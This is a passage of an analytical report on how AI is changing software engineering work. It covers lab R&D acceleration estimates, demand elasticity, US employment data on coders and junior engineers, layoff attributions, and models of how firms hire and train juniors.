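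On November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's role may have grown since the October report, or he may have meant help with parts of the work, which that report also describes. Both statements come from the company, but the October one rests on a stated assessment, so it deserves more weight until Google publishes a newer one.

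At Anthropic, by contrast, the outside group METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

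If the central estimate is right, AI is probably helping Anthropic with more than coding. If coding is 44 percent of the work, AI would have to make it almost instant to explain AI's part of the doubling. But this measures how fast models improve, not how much software a team delivers, and outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

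### Will AI take over deciding and delivering too?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, expect the bottleneck to last. They describe software work as a three-layer sandwich: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. AI compresses the middle layer. They argue that more capable models alone will not be enough to automate the outer two, and that engineers will therefore still be needed however well AI writes code.

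They also repeat a remark by Aaron Levie, a software executive, that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype but do not see the other 90 percent of the work, which turns it into a finished product. Taken literally, that figure means instant prototypes would raise output by only 11 percent.

The claim that more capable models will not be enough to speed up a whole team depends on obstacles that better models would not remove. Models may be bad at choosing what to build, but that is a limit on capability and is already easing. A bank faces a different kind of obstacle when it decides whether a frozen card should still pay a customer's insurance premium. A model could draft a sensible rule today, but someone with authority has to accept the risk of angry customers and answer to the regulator.

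The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the first kind to disappear soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Such an AI could choose features, plan a release and watch for errors as well as write the code. METR's work at Anthropic gives this some support. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

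The forecast relies heavily on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, and an AI lab is a favourable case. It can try an idea on its own models, while a bank may have to ask its customers or regulator first. Even if the forecast is right about what AI will be able to do, other firms may take years to let it make decisions. They might eventually do so, since employers already delegate decisions to people whose judgement they have come to trust.

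Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right that people remain necessary while the work changes enormously. If AI did nine-tenths of a team's current work instantly and people did the rest, the team could produce ten times as much software. A firm that wanted only twice as much could produce it with a fifth of the team.

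## Has AI reduced the number of software jobs?

The United States probably has fewer software jobs than it would have had without AI, but the total was still growing in early 2026. Growth has slowed sharply since 2022, and by November 2026 openings for engineers at technology companies had almost stopped rising. AI's share of the slowdown is uncertain because interest rates, tax rules and companies' hiring plans changed at about the same time.

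### What happens when software gets cheaper

Whether higher productivity reduces the number of software jobs depends on the elasticity of demand for software, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose AI multiplies each engineer's output by *k*, and competition brings the price down to 1/*k* of its old level. With an elasticity of *e*, customers buy *k*^*e* times as much software. Dividing that by the output per engineer gives the change in jobs:

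*k*^*e* / *k* = *k*^(*e* − 1)

If productivity doubles, the number of jobs rises to 1.41 times its old level if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls to 0.71 times if it is 0.5. The first two columns of results in the table use a team's overall speedup when coding takes 44 percent of its time and becomes twice or ten times as fast.

| Elasticity | Output per engineer × 1.28 | × 1.66 | × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
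| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.00 |

Prices may not fall that far, since software firms might keep part of the saving as profit or spend it on AI. If productivity doubles but the price falls by only 25 percent, customers with an elasticity of 1.5 buy 1.54 times as much, and firms need only 77 percent as many engineers to produce it. The elasticity would have to be above 2.4 for jobs to grow.

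Many engineers write software that their employer never sells. For a bank, for example, the relevant price is the cost of building a feature, and its demand for software depends on how many more features become worth building as that cost falls.

### Has demand kept up so far?

Demand for software has grown faster than developers' productivity for decades, according to Bessen, an economist at Boston University. Output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025, as programmers gained automated testing, cloud computing and open-source code. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so employers needed more developers.

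Bessen finds the same pattern since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Productivity growth rose from 3.9 to 6.0 percent a year, but the United States gained more than 400,000 developers and reached a record number in February 2026. He sees no reason why a further 50 percent improvement in productivity would not also add jobs.

If prices fell in step with productivity and nothing else affected demand, these growth rates would give an elasticity of about 2.3 at the older rate of productivity growth and 1.5 at the recent one. But businesses would have bought more software over those two decades even at constant prices, because smartphones and online shopping gave them new uses for it. Bessen counts new products as part of what better tools make possible, which is fair for some of them, but the true elasticity is probably lower than these figures and could be below 1.

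Bessen describes two ways the growth in jobs could end. First, customers could run out of uses for more software, as they did with cloth. In the 19th century, machines removed most of the labour needed to make cloth, but textile employment grew because people bought so much more of it. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Second, AI could produce software without any human labour, so extra demand would create no jobs for developers. Bessen thinks people are still needed for now to design products and verify that the software matches the design.

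### Fewer coders than expected

Crane and Soto looked for a change in the growth of coding jobs after ChatGPT's release. They count an occupation as coding if its O*NET rating for the importance of programming is at least 2.76 out of 5. These occupations employ about 5.7 million people, or 3.7 percent of American workers. Software developers, computer scientists and web developers make up about 70 percent of them. The rest include programmers and database administrators, but also physicists and people who program machine tools. Computer and information systems managers fall just below the threshold.

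Before ChatGPT's release, coder employment grew by about 4.9 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent for private employment overall. Since then, coder employment has grown by about 1 percent a year.

Crane and Soto also tested whether growth in the number of coders slowed because the industries that employ them had a bad few years. They calculated how many coders there would be if, in every industry, coder employment had grown as fast as employment in other occupations. If employment at insurers grows by 2 percent while the number of coders there falls by 1 percent, for example, poor business at insurers cannot explain the three-point gap, because it should have affected accountants too. Across all industries, coder employment growth relative to this benchmark was 3.2 percentage points a year slower after ChatGPT's release than before, which accounts for about four-fifths of the total slowdown.

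| | Coders' yearly growth before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT | Slowdown relative to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.2 points |
| Industries where over 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 3.6 points |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0 points |

The gap comes to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto do not claim that AI eliminated that many, partly because many would-be coders will have found work in other occupations.

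Bank tellers are one of the older cases used to check the method. The number of tellers in the United States stayed flat from about 1980 as cash machines spread. But banking grew a lot over that period, and there would have been far more tellers if they had kept their share of banking jobs. A technology can therefore hold down the number of jobs in an occupation for decades without the total falling.

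The estimate depends partly on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the results still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing also only partly fits AI as the cause. The gap widened noticeably only in the middle of 2024, which is consistent with AI taking time to become useful, but a formal statistical test put the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI.

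Bessen's figures seem hard to reconcile with Crane and Soto's at first. A growth rate of 1 percent would add fewer than 200,000 coders in three years, while Bessen finds an increase of more than 400,000 in developers alone. If both are right, other coding occupations must have shrunk, and some people who left them may now do much the same work under the title of developer. Crane and Soto still find the slowdown when they leave developers out.

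### Slower hiring without mass unemployment

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research review of studies up to the summer of 2026, concludes that AI has probably had only a small effect on total employment so far. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the 20 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the 20 percent least exposed. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 percent of firms said AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

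These results are compatible with a large effect on coders, because coders are a small part of the most exposed fifth of occupations and one who becomes a product manager is not unemployed. The unemployment rate for coders also excludes students who see few openings and choose another career. SIEPR reports that human resources executives mostly see AI's effects in merged roles and in jobs that companies decide not to fill. SIEPR also finds more evidence of harm among young workers than in the workforce as a whole.

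SIEPR also cites a finding that employment grew 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI, mostly at the firms that spent the most on it per employee. That is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing firms have more money to spend on new tools.

In 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of software developers and testers would grow by 15 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, and that the number of computer programmers would fall by 6 percent. The projected growth for developers and testers is 1.4 percent a year, much closer to the growth in the number of coders since ChatGPT's release than to the earlier rate of 4.9 percent. The Bureau relies heavily on past trends, so its projections would not account for a sudden jump in what AI can do.

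### Why the job figures disagree

By late 2026, measures of the job market for engineers conflicted. Job openings were far above their 2023 level and the number of developers had recently reached a record high, but hiring had halved and technology companies were announcing more layoffs than the year before.

This is partly because the total changes only by the difference between how many people join and how many leave. Suppose the bank has 1,000 engineers and in a good year loses 150 and hires 200. Later, when jobs elsewhere are scarce, only 60 leave and it hires 70. Its hiring has fallen by 65 percent, but it still ends the year with ten more engineers than it started with. Across a whole country, an engineer who moves from one employer to another counts as a hire without adding a job, so hiring also falls when fewer people change jobs.

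*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that openings for engineers at more than 9,000 technology companies grew by 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but by only 2.5 percent in the past year. There were fewer openings in November than in March. An opening means only that a company would like to hire. American companies have hired fewer software engineers every year since the peak of 239,000 in 2022, and hired about 113,000 in the 12 months to April 2026.

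Since January 2024, openings worldwide have risen by 44 percent, while hires in the United States have fallen by 17 percent. Rachitsky takes this to mean that good engineers are becoming harder to recruit. That may be true, but companies could also be creating more of their new jobs outside the United States, and some may be advertising posts that they are in no hurry to fill.

Since the start of 2023, openings for product managers have grown by 56 percent, compared with 43 percent for engineers. One would expect this if faster coding had made deciding what to build the bottleneck, but companies are not hiring more product managers than they used to.

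Job openings look stronger outside technology companies. SIEPR cites data from the job site Indeed showing that developer postings grew faster than postings for other occupations over the year to July. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the rise in American software listings at 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles. The difference fits Crane and Soto's finding that the number of coders has stopped growing in the industries that employ the most coders but is still growing elsewhere. However, postings are recovering from a low base, since developer postings on Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023.

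Layoff counts don't directly measure the number of software jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the job cuts that employers announced, as counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up 16 percent from a year earlier. Cuts across all industries fell 41 percent, but more than half of that drop came from the government, which had announced unusually many cuts in 2025. The technology figure includes recruiters, salespeople and other staff, leaves out engineers at banks, and doesn't account for people the companies hired in the same year.

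### Do companies blame AI for show?

Employers attributed 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026 to AI, up from 54,694 a year earlier, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures reported in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). The 2026 cuts attributed to AI were 21 percent of the total. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that these figures record the reasons employers give and are not an independent measure of the cause.

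The monthly pattern gives some reason to doubt these attributions. Employers attributed about 16,000 cuts a month to AI from January to July. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), they blamed AI for 28 percent of cuts in November, which is about 21,000. Subtracting both from the total leaves fewer than 3,000 a month from August to October. Changes in AI's ability to do people's work can't explain that drop and rebound. A few large announcements can change the count a lot, and some cover plans that will take years to carry out.

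Since March 2025, the form that companies must file with New York State before a mass layoff has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Companies that tick it must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

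This is unlikely to be chance. If each of the 160 companies had even a 5 percent probability of ticking the box, the probability that none did would be less than one in 3,000. Either AI had almost nothing to do with these layoffs or the companies preferred not to admit it.

Companies have different incentives in public announcements and on government forms. An announcement about AI can reassure investors that a company is becoming more efficient, while admitting that it hired too many people suggests bad management. SIEPR notes that even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs. Naming a technology on a government form brings no such benefit and may provoke questions from unions or politicians. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, adds that the state has not given clear guidance on what counts.

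Announcements therefore probably overstate AI's role and the New York form probably understates it, so neither is a good basis for an estimate. Better records may come from California, which from July 2027 will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs. But layoff records don't show how many engineers companies decided not to hire.

### Paying for computers instead of people

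A company can cut jobs because of AI even if AI does none of the work, since money spent on data centres can't be spent on payroll. Microsoft may be an example. In October 2026 it offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada, Britain and India, about 27 percent of its total workforce, as ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026) reports. It had already announced 4,800 job cuts in July, many in its Xbox video game business.

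Microsoft publicly explained its voluntary exit offer as a way to give employees more choice over their next step, according to *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026). *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) connects the company's shrinking headcount to its need to cut costs while it invests billions in data centres for AI.

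Bramwell (2026) reports in *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake* that Microsoft expects few of the 60,000 employees who were offered buyouts to accept, and that it wants to control its labour costs without layoffs. If one in twenty accepted, the company would lose 3,000 people, or 1.3 percent of its staff. Some engineering teams cannot take part, which suggests that Microsoft still needs those engineers. Participants leave on December 31, so nobody can yet tell how many will be engineers or whether the company will replace them.

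The reason for the cuts affects whether the jobs are likely to return. If Microsoft is cutting staff to pay for data centres, it could hire again once it has built them or if investors object to the spending. Jobs that AI can now do are much less likely to return. The two causes overlap, because a company that expects AI to do more of its work has a reason to buy computers rather than hire people.

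### Other causes of the slowdown

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make new software projects less attractive because the projects cost money now and bring returns later. SIEPR cites two papers which find that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT came out. This is good evidence that AI did not start the decline. The rate rises explain less well why the job market for coders weakened further in the middle of 2024, about a year after the last increase.

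Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, when customers were spending more time and money online. Employment in the industries with the most coders grew by 4.7 percent a year between February 2020 and October 2022, compared with 3.8 percent before the pandemic, and has since shrunk by about 1 percent a year. Crane and Soto find that total employment in these industries is now at the level one would expect from their growth before the pandemic and how other industries have fared since.

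Interest rates and over-hiring can therefore explain much of what happened to technology companies as a whole. They don't explain as well why coders did worse than other workers in the same industry, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular or cancelled new software projects first. Both are plausible, and Crane and Soto's comparison cannot rule out either.

A tax change that especially affected software is unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for research and development costs, which usually include developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it all in the year they spent the money. Studies disagree about whether this reduced research spending. Crane and Soto find nearly as large a slowdown in industries where coders are rare and the tax change should matter less. Congress restored the immediate deduction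 for domestic research in July 2025, but hiring of engineers was still lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year before.

Offshoring is harder to rule out. If an American insurer moves its programming to India and keeps its accountants at home, coders become a smaller share of its American workforce, just as they would if AI had replaced them. Crane and Soto found that the occupations least exposed to AI generally did not show a similar slowdown. But many of those jobs have to be done on site, so they would not have moved abroad either. Offshoring would produce the combination of more openings worldwide and fewer hires in the United States, though none of these studies measured offshoring directly.

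Bessen's productivity figures suggest that AI has not raised productivity enough to account for the whole slowdown in job growth. Developers' productivity has grown 2.1 points a year faster since 2022 than before. Even if cheaper software had attracted no extra customers, that would have slowed job growth by only about 2.1 points a year, less than the 3.2 points that Crane and Soto find. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different groups of workers and Bessen calls his evidence preliminary.

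Companies' expectations about AI could explain some of the difference. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects AI to do more of its coding in two years may stop recruiting now, before its engineers have become any faster. Crane and Soto consider this possible but cannot distinguish it from a response to gains companies have already made. Companies that stopped hiring for this reason would have to resume if AI helped less than they expected.

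## Why are junior engineers hit harder than senior ones?

Junior engineers are doing worse than senior ones mainly because employers are hiring fewer beginners. Companies have not been dismissing young workers at unusual rates. AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring, since it does best at the small, well-specified tasks that beginners usually get, but studies disagree about how much. Total employment can stay steady despite this fall because beginners are a small share of the workforce.

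### What payroll records and résumés show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month through ADP's payroll records and divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15 percent in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

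The difference comes from hiring, not from young people leaving or losing their jobs more often. Their departure rate in exposed occupations has fallen since 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed ones.

These figures cover customer service and many other occupations as well as software, so 19 percent is not an estimate for engineers. The pattern barely changes when the economists leave out computer occupations, so over-hiring of engineers during the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. ADP's customers differ from the average employer. In a national Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2 percentage points by 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. But in professional, information and financial services, where many engineers work, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at 21 and 23 points.

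*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from 281,111 American firms to identify which ones use AI, because payroll records do not show this. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had since 2015.

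Relative to other firms, AI adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter from the start of 2023, and about one fewer junior left each quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this an 80 percent fall in hiring, but they divide by an average of five junior hires a quarter, which seems to include all the smaller firms. Adopters hired roughly 15 juniors a quarter, so the fall is closer to 27 percent. That also fits the employment figures better, since a net loss of about three juniors a quarter adds up to 17 or 18 after six quarters, or about 8 percent of the juniors at an average adopter.

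Danish records give less reason to blame AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay. Early-career employment had fallen in several exposed occupations, including software development, just as in the United States. But it had fallen no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Young workers' share of jobs in these occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that employers' use of chatbots can account for at most 0.14 points of that drop.

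Both findings could be right, because the two studies define adoption differently. About 43 percent of the Danish workplaces encouraged chatbots, while fewer than 4 percent of the American firms had advertised for someone to integrate AI. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to change how the company works. The Danish comparison would also miss any effect that adopters and other employers shared. If employers that didn't encourage chatbots also stopped hiring, because they expected AI to do the work later, the two groups would look the same.

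The Danish data end in December 2024 and the résumé data end in March 2025, so neither study provides much evidence about the coding agents of 2026. The Danish estimates for individual occupations, including software developers, are also imprecise.

### Did the fall begin too early?

The decline in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release, so the question for young workers is whether AI has since made it worse.

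In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had roughly undone the pandemic boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. If the fall had only been a correction, it should have stopped in late 2022.

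Something else could still have caused those 17 points. Junior employment at Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out, when coding tools were still too limited to do many juniors' jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do later. Executives were thinking about AI by then, since mentions of it in companies' calls with investors had tripled by the second quarter of 2023, but we can't test this explanation directly with the data.

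Interest rates explain little of the gap in either American study. In the ADP figures, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI is still 18 points after adjusting for how strongly each occupation usually reacts to rate rises. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that AI adopters had cut junior jobs more than other firms after unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021. But those unexpected rises were small compared with the increases of 2022 and 2023, so the test is least reliable for those two years, which matter most here.

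Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would hurt them with or without AI. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if there is another cause.

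Any general hiring slowdown also hurts beginners, because they still need to find a job. Hiring and departures have both fallen across the American economy since 2022. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, who should not depend on graduate recruitment.

The best evidence that AI plays a role is that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked and while agents were improving quickly. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks in their place. Occupations where people use it for help show no such pattern, and the link with automation weakens steadily with workers' age. AI is therefore more likely to have caused the recent widening than the initial drop in early 2023. The size of its effect is still somewhat uncertain. *No Widespread Displacement,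 but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that its estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method once they account for each firm's overall hiring.

### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Companies may not want more junior engineers, even though experiments generally find that AI speeds up inexperienced workers the most. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a simple model to explain why. AI takes over some simple tasks completely and shortens the time juniors need for the rest, so a company needs fewer juniors for a given amount of work. However, juniors with AI may also become good enough to take over some of the seniors' tasks, which would increase the number of juniors a company needs.

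After ChatGPT's release, the tasks most exposed to AI became less common in junior job advertisements at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms, but not in senior ones. Junior advertisements did not gain the tasks that used to appear mainly in senior ones. The decline in exposed tasks is only marginally significant, and an advertisement may not match what a new recruit ends up doing.

How automation affects workers depends on which of their tasks it takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists Autor and Thompson treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. When a technology takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and entry becomes more difficult. Pay falls and entry becomes easier when the technology takes over the hard tasks, because more people can do what is left.

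Suppose an engineer at the bank spends half the week building simple screens and half on payment checks. If AI builds the screens, the bank needs fewer engineers, and every one of them has to understand payments. Few new graduates do, so the bank competes for experienced people and pays them more. If AI takes over the payment checks instead, the engineer is left to adjust screens and test them on different phones. Many more people could do that, so the bank could hire beginners and pay less.

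Coding has so far looked more like the case where AI builds the screens, since AI still struggles with the unwritten habits that engineers learn on the job. In the ADP records, young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers have done better in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. But the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, because textbook knowledge and degrees are correlated.

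Pay data support the theory less strongly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Young software developers' pay did rise somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, but the difference later shrank. Some of that faster rise may not have come from raises, since average pay among young developers goes up if companies stop hiring the lowest-paid ones. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's income.

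The effect could also reverse as AI improves. If agents learn to design systems and review code reliably, they will take over the tasks that make senior engineers scarce. Seniors' pay could then fall, while beginners might find it easier to get in, as long as people still did some of the work. The effect also depends on how companies use AI. In the model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), firms demand more skill from recruits when AI automates workers' tasks and less when it augments workers.

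### How many juniors does a company need?

Companies also hire juniors because they will need seniors later. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, build a model around this. Each year a share *dh* of seniors and a share *dl* of juniors leave, and a junior who stays has a chance *q* of becoming a senior. For the number of seniors to stay constant, new seniors have to replace the ones who leave:

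*q*(1 − *dl*) × juniors = *dh* × seniors

In the long run, the number of juniors per senior is therefore

*dh* / ((1 − *dl*)*q*)

Suppose the bank has 100 senior engineers and 250 juniors. Each year 10 seniors leave, so *dh* is 0.1, and 50 juniors leave, so *dl* is 0.2. If 5% of the remaining 200 juniors become seniors (*q* = 0.05), those 10 promotions replace the seniors who left, so the bank keeps its number of seniors steady with 2.5 juniors per senior.

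If AI helped juniors learn twice as fast, *q* would be 0.1 and the bank would need only 1.25 juniors per senior. With *q* above 0.125, it would have more seniors than juniors, a shape that Friebel and colleagues call a diamond rather than a pyramid. AI could also slow learning if juniors let it do their thinking. If it halved *q*, the bank would need five juniors per senior. Friebel and colleagues cite evidence for both possibilities. AI has helped new workers improve faster in some jobs, but students who had unrestricted access to it did worse in exams taken without it.

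The formula does not include productivity. If AI doubled everyone's output and the bank had no extra work, it would need half as many seniors and half as many juniors, so the ratio would still be 2.5. In this model, AI can affect the long-run mix of juniors and seniors only by changing how fast people learn or how often they leave.

### The year without a graduate intake

The short run is much harder on juniors. A company already has its seniors, so it adjusts by hiring fewer beginners.

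In a normal year, the bank hires 60 juniors to replace the 50 who leave and the 10 who become seniors. Suppose a senior does three times as much work as a junior, and AI makes everyone 10 percent more productive while the amount of work stays the same. The 100 seniors can then do the work of 110, which leaves less for the juniors, and each junior also does more, so the bank needs only 200 juniors. After departures and promotions it has 190 of the original 250, so it hires 10.

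| | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors hired that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 250 | 60 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 98 | 206 | 54 |
| Year 3 | 96 | 211 | 54 |
| Long run | 91 | 227 | 55 |

A 10 percent gain in productivity has cut junior hiring by 83 percent, even though the bank has dismissed nobody and AI has helped juniors and seniors equally. This matches the main pattern in the American data, where junior hiring fell and senior employment did not. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that AI is better at juniors' work than at seniors'.

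The bank freezes hiring only if it has no use for the extra capacity. If cheaper software led it to take on 10 percent more work, it would still need all 250 juniors and would hire 60 as before. If AI improves only once, hiring mostly recovers within a year. If AI adds another 10 percent to capacity every year and the workload never grows, the bank hires 10 juniors, then eight or nine, then seven.

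Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter the job market during a hiring freeze a lost cohort. Fewer of them get jobs, so fewer learn the skills that would make them seniors. If the freeze is severe enough, companies later run short of seniors and hire juniors in large numbers to make up for it. This next cohort finds plenty of openings and less competition for promotion. Once those recruits become seniors, companies have too many seniors and freeze hiring again.

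These cycles do not occur at the bank. After a productivity gain, the number of seniors drops below its long-run level only if a senior is more than (1 − *dh*)/(*q*(1 − *dl*)) times as productive as a junior. With the bank's figures, this threshold is 22.5. If a senior is three times as productive, the number of seniors falls gradually from 100 to 91 without dropping below its long-run level. In the example that Friebel and colleagues use to show the cycles, 41 percent of seniors leave in each period and a junior who stays has a 79 percent chance of becoming a senior, so each period would have to represent several years.

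However, the bank's figures may understate the risk of a shortage. The model gives every junior the same chance of promotion each year, so some become seniors after only one year. If engineers need about six years of experience, companies that stopped hiring in 2023 would not notice the missing seniors until about 2029, and could not train replacements quickly. The harm to people who graduate during a hiring freeze is more certain than a later shortage.

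### Who pays for training?

In the basic version of the model, pay is proportional to productivity. If one senior does the work of three juniors, a company can hire either the senior or the three juniors and will not pay more for one option than the other, so the senior earns three times a junior's pay. Juniors accept low pay because the job also gives them a chance of becoming a senior.

Suppose a graduate could earn $100,000 a year in another occupation, and people value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. With the bank's figures, the formula gives juniors about $71,000 and seniors about $212,000. If AI makes seniors four times as productive as juniors instead of three times, juniors get $62,000 and seniors get $246,000. If it makes seniors ten times as productive, juniors get $35,000.

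In this model, juniors accept lower income in exchange for training. A graduate with rent and student debt may be unable to afford that, however good the prospects. There is also no sign of this trade in the data so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear relationship between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay. Pay in the model adjusts at once and the number of workers takes years to settle, but payroll records show a change in the number of young workers and hardly any in their base pay.

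Friebel and colleagues also assume that a junior's work is always worth more than the junior could earn elsewhere. Garicano and Rayo (2025) treat training as an apprenticeship, in which beginners do simple work for experts in return for learning the trade. That arrangement is at risk if AI makes the simple work nearly worthless. Garicano and Rayo study how much each person learns, while Friebel and colleagues study how many trained people companies end up with.

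Suppose a junior engineer costs the bank $100,000 a year and takes up $40,000 worth of senior engineers' time, but writes simple code worth $150,000. The bank makes $10,000 a year and gets a trained engineer at the end. If AI can write the same code for $5,000, the junior's code is worth only $5,000 to the bank, which then loses $135,000 a year on the junior.

The bank might pay for the training if it expected to earn the money back later. But another bank that trains nobody can offer the new senior a higher salary, and the more valuable AI makes experienced engineers, the more that bank can afford to offer. When seniors are equally useful everywhere, as in the basic model, no company has a reason to train people for its own future. Each can hire seniors that others have trained, until there are too few for all of them.

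Companies have more reason to train people when experience at the company is worth more than experience elsewhere. When Friebel and colleagues extend their model to this case, firms promote only from within, so a firm loses value if it runs out of juniors to promote. They quote Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, who called the idea of firing juniors because AI can do their jobs "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" and asked what would happen in ten years, when nobody had learned anything.

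Universities could take over some of the training, and students or taxpayers would pay for it. But universities mostly teach what is already in books, which is also the material AI handles best. Students would not learn in a software engineering course why a particular bank's payment system must never restart on the last Friday of the month.

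## Which parts of a manager's job can AI take over first?

AI will probably take over an engineering manager's status reports and scheduling first, and answering for the team's results last. The order of the tasks in between depends largely on how soon anyone can tell whether a decision was right. AI models choose the better of two technical directions fairly often when they already have the evidence, but do no better than guessing when it appears only after much more work. Most of the evidence on management comes from tests of AI models rather than from managers at work, so it is weaker than the evidence on coding.

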